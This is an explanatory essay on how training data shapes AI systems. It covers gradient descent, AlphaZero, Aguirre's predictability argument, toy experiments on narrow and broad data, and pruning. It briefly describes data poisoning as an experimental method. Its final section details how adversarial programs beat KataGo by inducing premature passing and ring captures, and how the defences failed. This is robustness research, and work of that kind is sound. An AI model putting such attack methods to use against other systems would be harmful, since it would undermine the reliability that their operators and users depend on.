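# How training data shapes what an AI system can do, and why general datasets are hard to control

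## What training data is, and what separates narrow from general systems

Training data is the set of examples, or the record of experience, that a training procedure uses to adjust an AI system. A conventional computer program is a list of instructions that somebody wrote, whereas the makers of a modern AI system choose a mathematical structure and a measure of success, supply data, and let a long series of automatic adjustments produce the finished system. The data therefore strongly affects what the system can do and how it behaves.

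Developers train a narrow AI system to do one task or a small set of tasks, such as playing chess or recognising faces. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many tasks, including ones its developers did not explicitly train it to do. People can describe and largely check a narrow system's dataset, whereas a general-purpose model learns from a large share of what humans have written, which nobody can read in full. Researchers disagree about whether this makes general-purpose models harder to predict and control, and they are increasingly running experiments to find out.

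### How a neural network learns

Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. An input, such as a photograph, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies and adds those numbers according to its parameters and passes the result to the next layer, and the last layer's numbers are the output. GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, had 1.5 billion parameters (Radford, Wu et al., *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019). Mistral Large 4, a recent French model, has 1 trillion (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026).

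The parameters start out as random numbers, so at first the output is worthless. Training improves it by reducing the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. Suppose the photograph shows a dog, and the network gives the label "dog" a probability of 20 per cent. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, here −ln 0.2, or about 1.6; complete confidence in the right answer would bring it to zero. Calculus then yields, for every parameter at once, the direction in which a tiny change would lower the loss, and the procedure moves each parameter a little that way:

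θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇L

Here θ is all the parameters together, ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each of them, and η is the step size. The next time the model processes the same photograph, it gives "dog" a probability of perhaps 21 per cent. This procedure, called gradient descent, repeats the step over millions or billions of examples, and no person chooses the value of any single parameter.

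After training, the parameters stay fixed and the network runs on inputs that were not in its data. It handles them well to the extent that training captured patterns they share with the training data. The range of inputs in the training data, and how often each kind occurs, is the training distribution. Developers normally test a system on examples set aside from this distribution, so a good score guarantees little about other kinds of input. Radford and colleagues described this problem in the systems of 2019, which they called "narrow experts". Image classifiers and reading-comprehension systems did well on the usual tests but behaved erratically on more varied inputs. The researchers suspected that the common practice of training on a single task in a single domain was largely to blame.

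### From a corpus to an assistant

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its training data is a large collection of text called a corpus, which software splits into tokens that average about three quarters of an English word. The model is trained to predict each token from the tokens before it. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the corpus. Nobody has to label the data, because the next token in the text is the correct answer. This first and longest stage of training is called pretraining. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts.

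After pretraining, a model continues text but does not yet reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent. One technique is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller dataset, such as a collection of well-written answers or radiological images. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model acts and receives a reward or a penalty, and training makes rewarded actions more likely. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check of code or a mathematics answer. The training data here is experience from an environment, and nobody can collect all of it beforehand because the model's own attempts produce it.

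### A chess program and a language model

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind, learned chess entirely from such experience. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules and random starting parameters, and had it play 44 million games against itself in nine hours. The network takes in a board position and puts out two things: a probability for each move, *p*, and a forecast of the result, *v*, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search procedure uses both to look ahead, and arrives at move probabilities π that are better than the network's own. Once the game has ended with result *z*, training lowers the loss

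*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − π·log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The term (*z* − *v*)² penalises wrong forecasts of the result, π·log *p* pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and *c*‖θ‖² keeps the parameters small. The finished program lost none of the 100 games in a match against Stockfish, a champion chess engine.

AlphaZero's chess dataset is huge but easy to describe, because every example is a position the program reached by playing legal moves against itself. The possible outputs are just as easy to describe. The network can only assign probabilities to 4,672 encoded moves, and the program sets the illegal ones to zero, so AlphaZero can't output anything except a chess move.

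Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm and network design for Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, but trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network that has learned chess or shogi cannot play Go well. Each trained network is therefore narrow, even though the method is general. The designers also built each game's board and moves into the network's inputs and outputs, so this is not a clean test of what data does.

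The training data of a language model can't be described in a single sentence. Mellum 2 is a model of moderate size, with 12 billion parameters. Its predecessor completed code inside JetBrains' programming tools, but Mellum 2 is general-purpose. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) states that Mellum 2 was pretrained on about 10.6 trillion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026), which describes the data behind an open project called Marin, reports that other recent models whose weights anyone can download learned from 15 to 40 trillion tokens. For its latest large run, the Marin team started from 152 datasets containing 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. One person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 144,000 years to read them all.

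Software has to check the data instead. Marin's software removed 2.33 billion duplicate documents, searched for the answers to published tests by matching sequences of 13 words, and sorted the rest into 40 topics and five quality grades. Labels were unreliable. Held warns that a file labeled as training material may contain test questions from an existing benchmark.

### Aguirre's argument from predictability

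In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) bases an argument about predictability on the contrast between narrow and general systems, and proposes that developers build controllable tools instead of highly capable, autonomous general systems. He distinguishes a system's scope (the domains in which it operates) from its behaviour (the sorts of things it does) and its results (its particular outputs). Ordinary software can surprise people with its results, but it rarely does anything that its programmers did not design it to do. Similarly, a top chess program plays moves that no human could predict, since a human who could predict them could also beat it, but it only plays chess. Aguirre sees narrow AI in general this way, with behaviour that is predictable even when its results are not.

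Aguirre argues that a general-purpose model can be unpredictable in scope and behaviour as well as in results because of its data. A web corpus contains text that people produced while doing countless tasks, such as translating, debugging programs, drafting contracts and consoling each other. To predict such text well, a model must in effect learn to perform those tasks. Nobody listed them, so nobody knows in advance which ones the model will learn. His example is GPT-4, whose developers trained it to generate text accurately and found that it had acquired many abilities they had neither predicted nor intended.

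Radford and colleagues had given the core of this argument six years earlier, in a form that is easier to check. In a corpus where English sentences appear next to their French translations, a translation system is ordinarily trained to minimise its loss on the French tokens, given the English, while a language model is trained to minimise its loss on all the tokens, including the French ones. A language model with the lowest possible loss on the whole text would therefore also have the lowest possible loss on the translations. No real model reaches that loss, and one with limited parameters may improve on common patterns without ever learning a rare task. The argument explains why predicting text favours learning tasks, but not which tasks a given model will learn or how well.

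GPT-2's training corpus, WebText, held about 8 million documents from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. Radford and colleagues used this method because they judged that filtering a full web scrape by hand would cost far too much. They also removed non-English pages, an example of data filtering, which means removing chosen material from a corpus before training. GPT-2 could still translate French into English, though poorly. It scored 11.5 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, while the best system that had learned without paired texts scored 33.5. The result surprised the team, so they ran a language detector over the corpus and found about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text, or one part in 4,000. Some of it was in English pages that quoted a French phrase and then translated it. This French text is an example of leakage, which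 is material that gets into a corpus even though its makers meant to keep it out.

The ability plausibly came from the French that remained in the corpus, which fits the view that abilities come from data. But the people who had built and filtered the corpus did not expect the result, which fits Aguirre's view. Model size also mattered. Radford and colleagues trained four models of different sizes on the same corpus. On a set of factual questions, the smallest got no more than 1 per cent right and the largest got 4.1 per cent.

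Aguirre argues that training a language model on the single task of predicting words leads to a surprisingly general system, because predicting text well takes many different capabilities. He therefore considers it misleading to call the model narrow, as some people do, on the grounds that it has only one training task. Reinforcement learning broadens the model further, he adds, since thousands of people reward it for good work on many kinds of request. AlphaZero supports his argument from the opposite direction, since using a single loss function for chess, shogi and Go produced three narrow networks. The variety of the training data is a better guide to a system's breadth than the number of things its loss function measures.

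The argument has two weaknesses. Half of it is close to a definition, as Aguirre grants when he calls predictable scope and behaviour "just another way to define narrow AI". Whether actual task-specific systems behave predictably within their task is a separate, empirical question. Sources also disagree about which systems are narrow. Aguirre lists DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold as narrow, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because people can adapt such models to various tasks involving molecules.

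In a note, Aguirre gives three sources of unpredictability: often nobody can tell what an algorithm will do without running it, outputs contain randomness, and training can produce abilities that no one expected. A chess program can have the first two as well, so it is mainly the third that separates general systems from narrow ones. Aguirre also claims that today's general systems are unpredictable even in principle, which seems too strong if it means that nothing about them follows from the inputs to training. He says that more computation reliably improves clearly defined scores. And the Marin team, as Held describes, ran just over 1,000 small training experiments with different mixtures of data, fitted a formula that estimates test scores from the mixture, and used it to choose the final mixture. Developers can therefore forecast some averages, but it is much harder to say in advance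 whether a particular ability or habit will appear.

### Four claims and the evidence on them

Aguirre's argument, and others like it, draw on four claims that can be true or false separately.

1. Data determines competence: a system does well at what its training data gives it occasion to learn, and worse elsewhere.
2. Data determines behaviour: the data also shapes which of the many things a system can do it actually tends to do.
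3. General datasets are harder to predict: even someone who knows what a broad corpus contains cannot reliably work out what a model will learn from it.
4. General datasets are harder to vet: people cannot establish what a broad corpus contains, or be sure that they have taken out what they wanted to take out.

Training data only partly determines what an AI system can do, since GPT-2 models of different sizes had different abilities despite being trained on the same corpus. The testable claim is that changing the data while holding everything else fixed changes the system. A system's abilities also differ from its usual behaviour. A model that can write an insulting letter, for example, may almost never write one. Predicting what a system will do is different from checking its training data. DeepMind's researchers could be confident that AlphaZero would only play chess without looking at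 any of its 44 million games, while a team that had read every page of a small corpus might still be surprised by the resulting model.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these claims. Learning theory and toy experiments show mechanisms clearly in settings where researchers know everything in the data, but large models may not work the same way. The record of task-specific systems helps show whether narrow training makes systems predictable. For general models, statistical tracing estimates which documents contributed to a given output or ability, and inspections of web-scale datasets give direct evidence about how well such data can be vetted. Some researchers also limit what a model can learn from by training it on a bounded corpus, such as text from before a given year.

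Other experiments change the training data and measure the effect. Researchers may filter out one subject, called the forget domain, and test whether the model becomes bad at it while still doing well at everything else, called the retain domain. They may instead add a small amount of material. Planting documents in training data to change how a model behaves is called data poisoning, and the same kind of experiment can show how ordinary text about AI affects the behaviour of AI models.

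Outsiders can rarely run such studies on the most capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes disclosure about training data as limited and inconsistent, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets.

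## What learning theory and toy experiments say about data and ability

### The loss as a weighted sum over tasks

Because the loss is an average over training examples, it splits into parts if every example belongs to exactly one task:

L = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + … = Σ pₖLₖ

Here Lₖ is the average loss on task k, and pₖ is the share of the training data that comes from task k. Real text doesn't divide neatly into tasks, since one sentence may call for grammar, geography and arithmetic at once. The formula is exact for artificial datasets, and Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) write the loss of their toy networks this way in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*.

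The slope that gradient descent follows splits in the same way: ∇L = Σ pₖ∇Lₖ. A task that makes up a tenth of the data has a weight of 0.1 in this sum. A task with pₖ = 0 drops out, so training doesn't push the network to do that task well or badly.

A network will still produce some output when a user gives it a task that was missing from its training data. A training step of size η changes the loss on task k by about −η∇Lₖ·∇L. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) uses this approximation to measure how much an update helps a particular example. If task k is missing from the data, ∇L contains only the gradients of the other tasks. If those gradients point in roughly the same direction as the gradient of the missing task, the network improves at that task without any data on it. If they point in the opposite direction, it gets worse.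 If the tasks depend on separate parameters, its performance on the missing task doesn't change.

Nam and colleagues solved the case of separate parameters exactly. In their model, the strength Rₖ of skill k after training for a time T is

Rₖ/S = 1 / (1 + (S/Rₖ(0) − 1)·e^(−2η(dₖ/D)ST))

where S is full strength, Rₖ(0) is the strength at the start, and dₖ/D is the fraction of the D training examples that need the skill. With dₖ = 0 the exponential equals 1, and the formula reduces to Rₖ = Rₖ(0) however long training lasts. A skill without examples stays where the random starting parameters put it.

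Ordinary networks share parameters between tasks, and sharing can produce abilities that no training example demonstrates. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator on large red circles and on three variants that each changed the shape, the colour or the size. The generator later produced combinations absent from its data, first those that differed from a trained combination in one property, then small blue triangles, which differ in two. An image counts as correct only if all three properties are right, so the success rates multiply. A generator that gets each property right half the time succeeds on about 13 per cent of images, and one that gets each right 90 per cent of the time succeeds on 73 per cent, so steady progress on each property can look like a sudden new ability.

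A system can fail at a new task even when the task shares parts with those it was trained on. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026), robot controllers trained on a sparse selection of task combinations succeeded on 0.4 per cent of the combinations missing from that selection. After fine-tuning on a single demonstration of each task in the full set, they succeeded on 54.7 per cent. The researchers conclude that the controllers had learned the individual movements in the first round of training, but not which movements an unfamiliar instruction called for. In both experiments, the researchers knew exactly what was in the data, but they could not have predicted from the data alone which missing combinations would work.

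### Three limits on a narrow system

Both a system's outputs and its training data can keep it narrow. Suppose a classifier takes in images of handwritten digits and has five outputs, labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its developers train it only on even digits. If someone then gives it a 7, it must call the 7 even, whatever its parameters are, because the outputs are five probabilities that add up to 1. Which even digit it picks depends on how the shape of the 7 resembles the shapes in the training data.

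If the classifier instead has ten outputs, one for each digit, and is trained on the same data, its structure no longer prevents the answer "7". With the usual logarithmic loss, the slope of the loss with respect to a wrong label's score equals the probability the classifier gave that label. This is always positive, so every even digit in the data pushes the score for "7" down. The trained classifier will almost certainly still label a 7 as an even digit, but now only because of the data, and training on a modest number of labelled 7s would change its behaviour.

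The training objective also affects what a network can do, even when the data does not change. The same images of even digits could train a network to compress an image and then redraw it. Those digits contain straight strokes, corners and curves, so the network might redraw a 7 quite well even though its data contained no 7s.

A system's inputs and outputs, its objective and its data therefore limit it in different ways. The limit on outputs is by far the strongest, because it holds for every possible dataset and every possible input. Much of the predictability that Aguirre attributes to narrow AI comes from this limit, as with AlphaZero's fixed list of moves. A language model outputs text, which can express an answer to almost any task, so its limits have to come from its objective and data. Restricting a system's outputs does not make its answers right, however, and the classifier with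 five outputs predictably labels every 7 as an even digit.

### Common skills first

The weighted sum also suggests an order of learning, since a task with a large share of the data contributes more to each step. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this into a theory of how language models improve. They suppose that predicting text requires a great many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta, and that a network either has learned a given quantum or has not. They rank the quanta by how often the data calls for them, and assume that the frequencies follow a power law:

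pₖ ∝ k^(−(α+1))

If a network learns skills, or quanta, in order of frequency and has learned the first n, the loss it could still remove comes from the rest and is proportional to n^(−α). If it also needs some minimum number of examples of each quantum, the number of quanta it learns from D examples grows as D^(1/(α+1)). With α = 0.4, the hundredth most common quantum is about 630 times rarer than the first, and learning ten times as many quanta takes about 25 times as much data.

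To test the theory, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 small puzzles whose frequencies followed this law. As they added data, their networks' average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped abruptly, roughly in order starting with the most frequent. Nam and colleagues later fitted a single number to the learning of one such puzzle and used it to predict when a network would learn each of five. Researchers can thus predict a good deal when they know the list of skills and their frequencies. With a web corpus, they have only the average loss, so they can extend a smooth curve but can't tell from it which skill comes next.

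The theory also implies that a model trained on more data from the same mixture mostly gains rarer skills, provided that the added text is new. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that repeating the same corpus creates no new rare skills.

Evidence from real language models fits the theory less neatly. Michaud and colleagues examined how well Pythia models of different sizes, trained on about 300 billion tokens, predicted individual tokens. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one size, as the theory predicts. For most, it fell at several sizes, which suggests that predicting a typical token draws on many skills at once. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory accurately predicts the benefit of larger networks but usually underestimates the benefit of longer training. It proposes an alternative "domino" model, in which finishing one skill triggers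 the learning of the next.

Minniti and colleagues also take difficulty into account, estimating that the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to κ/p, where p is again the frequency and κ measures how hard the skill is given what the network has already learned. For example, the function x⁸ is hard to learn directly but easy for a network that can already square a number, since it only has to square three times. In an experiment with pairs of puzzles in which one builds on the other, they varied only how often each appeared. When the two were about equally common, the networks learned the simpler puzzle first and could build on it. When the harder puzzle was five times as common, most networks learned it first, apparently by a direct shortcut. The same tasks in different proportions seem to have led to different internal methods, which makes it harder to infer how a network will solve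 a task from a list of what its dataset contains. Minniti and colleagues have not tested this on language models.

Real language models learn skills in a more regular order than these results might suggest. For *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 that chained simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested copies of models saved during training, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders in which the models became able to do the tasks averaged 0.81, where 1 would be an identical order. The correlation was 0.87 even between a model trained mainly on code and one trained mainly on ordinary language. In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task appeared no earlier than its components, while in 19 it appeared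 before one of them and in 3 before both.

This consistency counts somewhat against the claim that nobody can predict what a model will learn from a broad corpus. But Liu and colleagues tested only simple tasks that they had chosen in advance. The consistency also depended on using a fixed accuracy threshold, and it weakened a lot when they measured each model against its own best performance. All the models had learned from broad corpora, so the study can't show what happens when a corpus lacks the simpler tasks.

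### Why narrow data can be insufficient

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) ran that experiment on an artificial task to find out whether developers can make a strong narrow system by training it on the narrow task alone.

Their task builds on a puzzle called sparse parity. A network receives a string of zeros and ones, of which only a few positions matter, and must output 1 if those positions contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Nobody tells the network which positions matter. It has to work them out from examples of strings and answers. In the compositional version, extra control bits at the front of the string select the puzzle. Suppose the first control bit selects positions 1 and 4, and the second selects positions 2 and 5. With both switched on, all four positions count:

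| Control bits | Task bits | Positions that count | Bits in those positions | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 101110 | 1, 4 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 101110 | 2, 5 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 101110 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |

The last answer is also the parity of the two answers above it, so a network that can solve both simple puzzles only has to combine their answers.

The experiment used 64 task bits and four simple puzzles of four positions each, so the composite puzzle depended on 16 positions. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple puzzles and the composite one. Of these, 27 learned the composite puzzle within 2 billion examples, most within about 200 million. They trained another 40 on the composite puzzle alone for 2 billion examples, and none learned it. The second group had at least as many composite examples as the first, since only a fifth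 of the mixture was composite.

Parity puzzles are hard to learn because changing any one of the 16 bits reverses the answer. A rule that uses only 15 of them is right exactly half the time, so gradient descent has almost no slope to follow. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a conjecture that the number of steps a standard network needs to learn the parity of k bits among d grows at least as fast as d^(k−1). For 4 bits among 64, that is 64³, or about 260,000. For 16 bits it is 64¹⁵, or about 10²⁷, which no computer could carry out. Michaud and colleagues suggest that their successful networks avoided learning the 16-bit parity directly by computing the four simple parities in an early layer and the parity of those four results in the next.

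One of their findings doesn't quite fit this explanation. Networks with a single hidden layer have no second layer in which to combine the results. They learned more slowly, but 19 of 40 still learned the composite puzzle from the mixture. Breadth evidently also helped in some way the explanation leaves out.

Other researchers have found the same kind of benefit in other settings. *Task Diversity Shortens the ICL Plateau* (2024) reports that networks trained to infer a rule from examples in their input learned each of several kinds of rule sooner when they trained on all of them together. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) offers an explanation based on a simplified model, in which the network first learns what the tasks have in common because every task contributes to learning it. This gives the network a head start on the parts specific to each task. *Learning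 through Internalization* (2026) shows that a single mixture of easier and harder stages can make a hard task learnable, even if the examples aren't ordered by difficulty.

In *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, Pérez-Guijarro (2025) proved that no efficient training method, present or future, can learn some tasks from data that matches the task, even though those tasks can be learned from data that looks nothing like it. The proof assumes, as most cryptographers believe, that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse (one-way functions). The task is to compute a function that depends on a secret key of n bits. The function looks random to anyone without the key, except on n special inputs, where its values spell out the key. A system trained on inputs drawn evenly from all 2ⁿ possibilities will almost never see a special one, so no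 efficient method can do much better than guessing. A system trained only on the special inputs can read off the key and compute the function correctly on every input.

Pérez-Guijarro also notes that the ordinary examples contain enough information for a learner with unlimited computing time. They are insufficient only because no efficient procedure can extract that information. Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, argue more generally that a well-chosen mismatch between training data and target task can make learning easier. It is not yet known how often such cases arise naturally, and Pérez-Guijarro's example works only because a few inputs are far more informative than the rest.

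Michaud and colleagues are similarly careful about their result. They call their task fairly contrived, say it is unclear whether real tasks show effects of similar strength, and point out that developers don't need to train self-driving cars on a broad corpus of text. They suggest only that such effects may partly explain why large general models are so good at many narrow tasks.

The "broad" dataset in their experiment held only five puzzles, all of which the researchers had designed, and anyone could describe it in a paragraph. The failed networks lacked the four prerequisites of their task. A developer who knew the prerequisites of a real task could add them and still have a small dataset that people can check, so the experiment doesn't show that ability requires a large, general dataset. But nobody has a full list of the prerequisites for a task such as writing good software, and training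 on everything is a way to include them without knowing what they are.

Researchers can also improve performance on poorly covered cases without adding more examples. Minniti and colleagues trained networks to turn numerals into English words, using 300 examples that gave little practice with zeros inside a number, as in 3002. An ordinary network got 84.9 per cent of a broad test set right, but only 61.7 per cent of the numbers with internal zeros. The researchers then wrote a short program for the task and used its intermediate steps as additional training targets. Accuracy rose to 94.7 per cent overall and 89.0 per cent on numbers with internal zeros. This method requires a task that people understand well enough to program.

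### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

If training on narrow data fails, developers could train a general model first and then extract the part they want. Michaud and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. *Pruning* deletes components of the network, such as neurons, the units that make up its layers. The researchers estimated how much removing each component would change the loss on the narrow task, deleted the components that mattered least, and then trained the remaining network on that task to recover lost performance. *Distillation* trains a new, smaller network to reproduce the large network's output probabilities.

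Researchers pruned small networks that had learned two unrelated composite parity puzzles, trying to keep one puzzle and remove the other. In many networks the two were entangled, and a little retraining often brought back some of the unwanted puzzle even after the heaviest pruning that the wanted one could survive. The degree of entanglement varied with the random starting parameters, so two networks with identical data and design could differ in whether a skill could be removed. In these toy networks, extra training with a penalty that drives whole neurons towards zero kept the unwanted puzzle from coming back.

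In the handwritten-digit experiment, the narrow task was to classify even digits. The general model had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons each and classified 98.7 per cent of all test digits correctly. Michaud and colleagues required each narrow model to reach 97 per cent accuracy on even digits, and compared how many neurons and how much data pruning, distillation and training from scratch needed. Pruning did best. Aggressive pruning could reliably reach the target with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, while the other two methods could not.

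For language models, the narrow task was predicting Python code. The researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters, and compared the results with small models they trained from scratch or distilled from a larger Llama model. For a given model size and amount of Python data, pruning was again clearly more efficient, though they call this finding tentative and did not tune every model fully.

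As a check, they also deleted components at random. Targeted pruning was better at first, but the difference disappeared with further training. In one comparison, when the model pruned by the targeted method had returned to the original loss of about 1.3, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of roughly 27 per cent, the randomly pruned model had a loss of 1.301. Michaud and colleagues take this as a sign that the features needed for Python are spread across the network, with no separate set of "Python neurons", or at least none that their method could find.

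To save computation, the researchers estimated the importance of most components instead of deleting each one and measuring the effect. For neurons, the estimates agreed fairly well with direct measurements, with a correlation of 0.80 on a logarithmic scale. For the channels that carry information between layers, the correlation was only 0.05, so the "targeted" deletion of channels was close to random. The researchers also did not test what else the pruned Python models could do. The experiment shows that pruning makes small models that are good at Python, but not whether those models have lost their other abilities, which is the kind of narrowness that matters for safety.

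How efficient pruning is also depends on whether one counts the tokens used to train the original model. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, pruned it to about half its size with the aim of keeping its general abilities, and trained the pruned version on 50 billion more. With one method that removes whole channels, the pruned model averaged 66.3 per cent on eight tests, against 59.9 per cent for a model of the same shape trained from scratch on the same 50 billion tokens. When the model trained from scratch got all 250 billion tokens, it scored 67.5 per cent. Only methods that delete individual parameters tended to keep a small advantage over training from scratch on all 250 billion. With the heaviest pruning, which removed 81 per cent of the parameters, there was almost no advantage even over training from scratch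 on 50 billion.

Pruning is also only a partial answer to the problem of controlling data. A model pruned from a general one starts with parameters learned from a web-scale corpus, so its developers inherit the effects of whatever they failed to notice in that corpus.

### Many skills or one algorithm

Michaud and colleagues end by asking what a general model is. It may be a large collection of separate mechanisms, each suited to particular tasks. Developers should then in principle be able to transfer the ones they want into a small specialised model. If instead the model's abilities come from a single algorithm that it applies to everything, a narrow system as strong as a general one could be very hard to build.

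Several groups have since looked for separate mechanisms inside language models, and what they find seems to depend on how they divide up the tasks. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, measured how the activity of each of 939,008 neurons in three models was divided among four groups of school and university subjects, including biomedicine and the humanities. No neuron had more than 60 per cent of its activity in a single group. When they repeated the measurement with English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, between 0.65 and 1.14 per cent of neurons passed that threshold. Switching off the 2 per cent of neurons most specific to one of these four badly damaged performance on it but barely affected the others.

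Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Chinese text and Python code consist of largely different tokens, so training on them changes different parameters, whereas questions about biology and physics use much the same English. This is plausible, but they compared finished models and did not test the explanation by training new ones on altered data. Even the separation between code and language was incomplete. Switching off the code neurons lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems written in English by 16 to 24 percentage points more than switching off the same number of random neurons.

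Other studies also find a mixture. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam (2026) pruned models already specialised in mathematics or code. Targeted pruning consistently beat random pruning, and deleting the 10 per cent or so of neurons most specific to the task made performance collapse. This need not contradict the earlier finding about random pruning, since a component can be important to a trained network and still be replaceable after enough further training. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) traces many abilities to small sets of attention heads, the components that let a language model combine information from different places in a text, but also identifies "universal" heads, whose removal damages many abilities at once.

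A general model seems to have partly separate skills built on shared machinery. A developer who wants to remove Chinese from a model can target a fairly distinct set of neurons, but Armstrong and colleagues found no such set for biology among the neurons they examined. Removing code may also remove much of the model's mathematical ability.

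## What task-specific systems have shown in practice

### AlphaZero inside and outside its game

AlphaZero is a well-documented case of great ability limited to one task. It had three copies, one each for chess, shogi and Go. Silver and colleagues tested each copy against one of the strongest programs for its game, in a 100-game match with one minute of thinking time per move.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
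|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training | 60 | – | 40 |

The copy of AlphaZero trained on chess overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, and its skill was broad within chess. Silver and colleagues started a further 100-game match against Stockfish from each of the 12 openings most popular with human players in an online database. AlphaZero had found all 12 for itself during training, and it won convincingly from each. But this skill would not help the chess copy play Go. *Learning to Play* suggests that if AlphaZero contains some element of general learning, it is in the structure of the networks.

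A system's competence can also vary within a single game. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tested AlphaZero on a simple game for which mathematicians can calculate perfect play. A winning move in this game leaves the opponent in a position with a Grundy value of zero, which means the opponent will lose against perfect play. On boards of 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 squares, AlphaZero found a winning move every time one existed. On boards of 9 × 10 and 10 × 11 squares, it typically missed its first chance to make one, and it played reliably well only near the end, when little of the board was left. Someone who knew that the training data consisted of self-play on a slightly oblong board would have had no obvious reason to expect this.

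### The positions missing from KataGo's games

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns from self-play, much as AlphaZero does, and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. While planning a move, it could look up what KataGo's network would do in any position, but it had no access to the network's parameters and had to follow the ordinary rules of Go.

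The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, although its training used only 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo's. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that forbade premature passing, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

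The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a different weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary led KataGo to build a large group that closed into a ring, then captured it. The adversary won 95.7 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps, called visits, per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even with 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72 per cent of 50 games. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, often until one move before the capture.

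The adversary was bad at Go, and human amateurs could beat it. But its trick was simple enough for people to learn. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help.

KataGo's developer explained the problem in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work on it. Races between surrounded groups come in an enormous number of variations. Self-play explores the normal ones fairly well but rarely produces ring-shaped groups, and what the network learns from other groups does not carry over to rings well enough. In the weighted sum from the previous section, rings are a task with a tiny share *p* of the data, so they contribute almost nothing to each training step. KataGo generated its own training data, and two strong players with the same habits seldom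 build rings, so rings were rare even though nobody deliberately left them out.

From mid-December 2022, KataGo's official training run started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from hand-written ring positions. This worked well against the existing adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network using 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it began winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested later versions of this defence and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The table shows how each defence performed against attacks that the two teams developed after it was in place.

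| Defence | Wins for the new attack | KataGo's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 95.7% | 4,096 |
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 network | 47% | 4,096 |
| More such positions, May 2024 network | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Different type of network | 78% | 65,536 |

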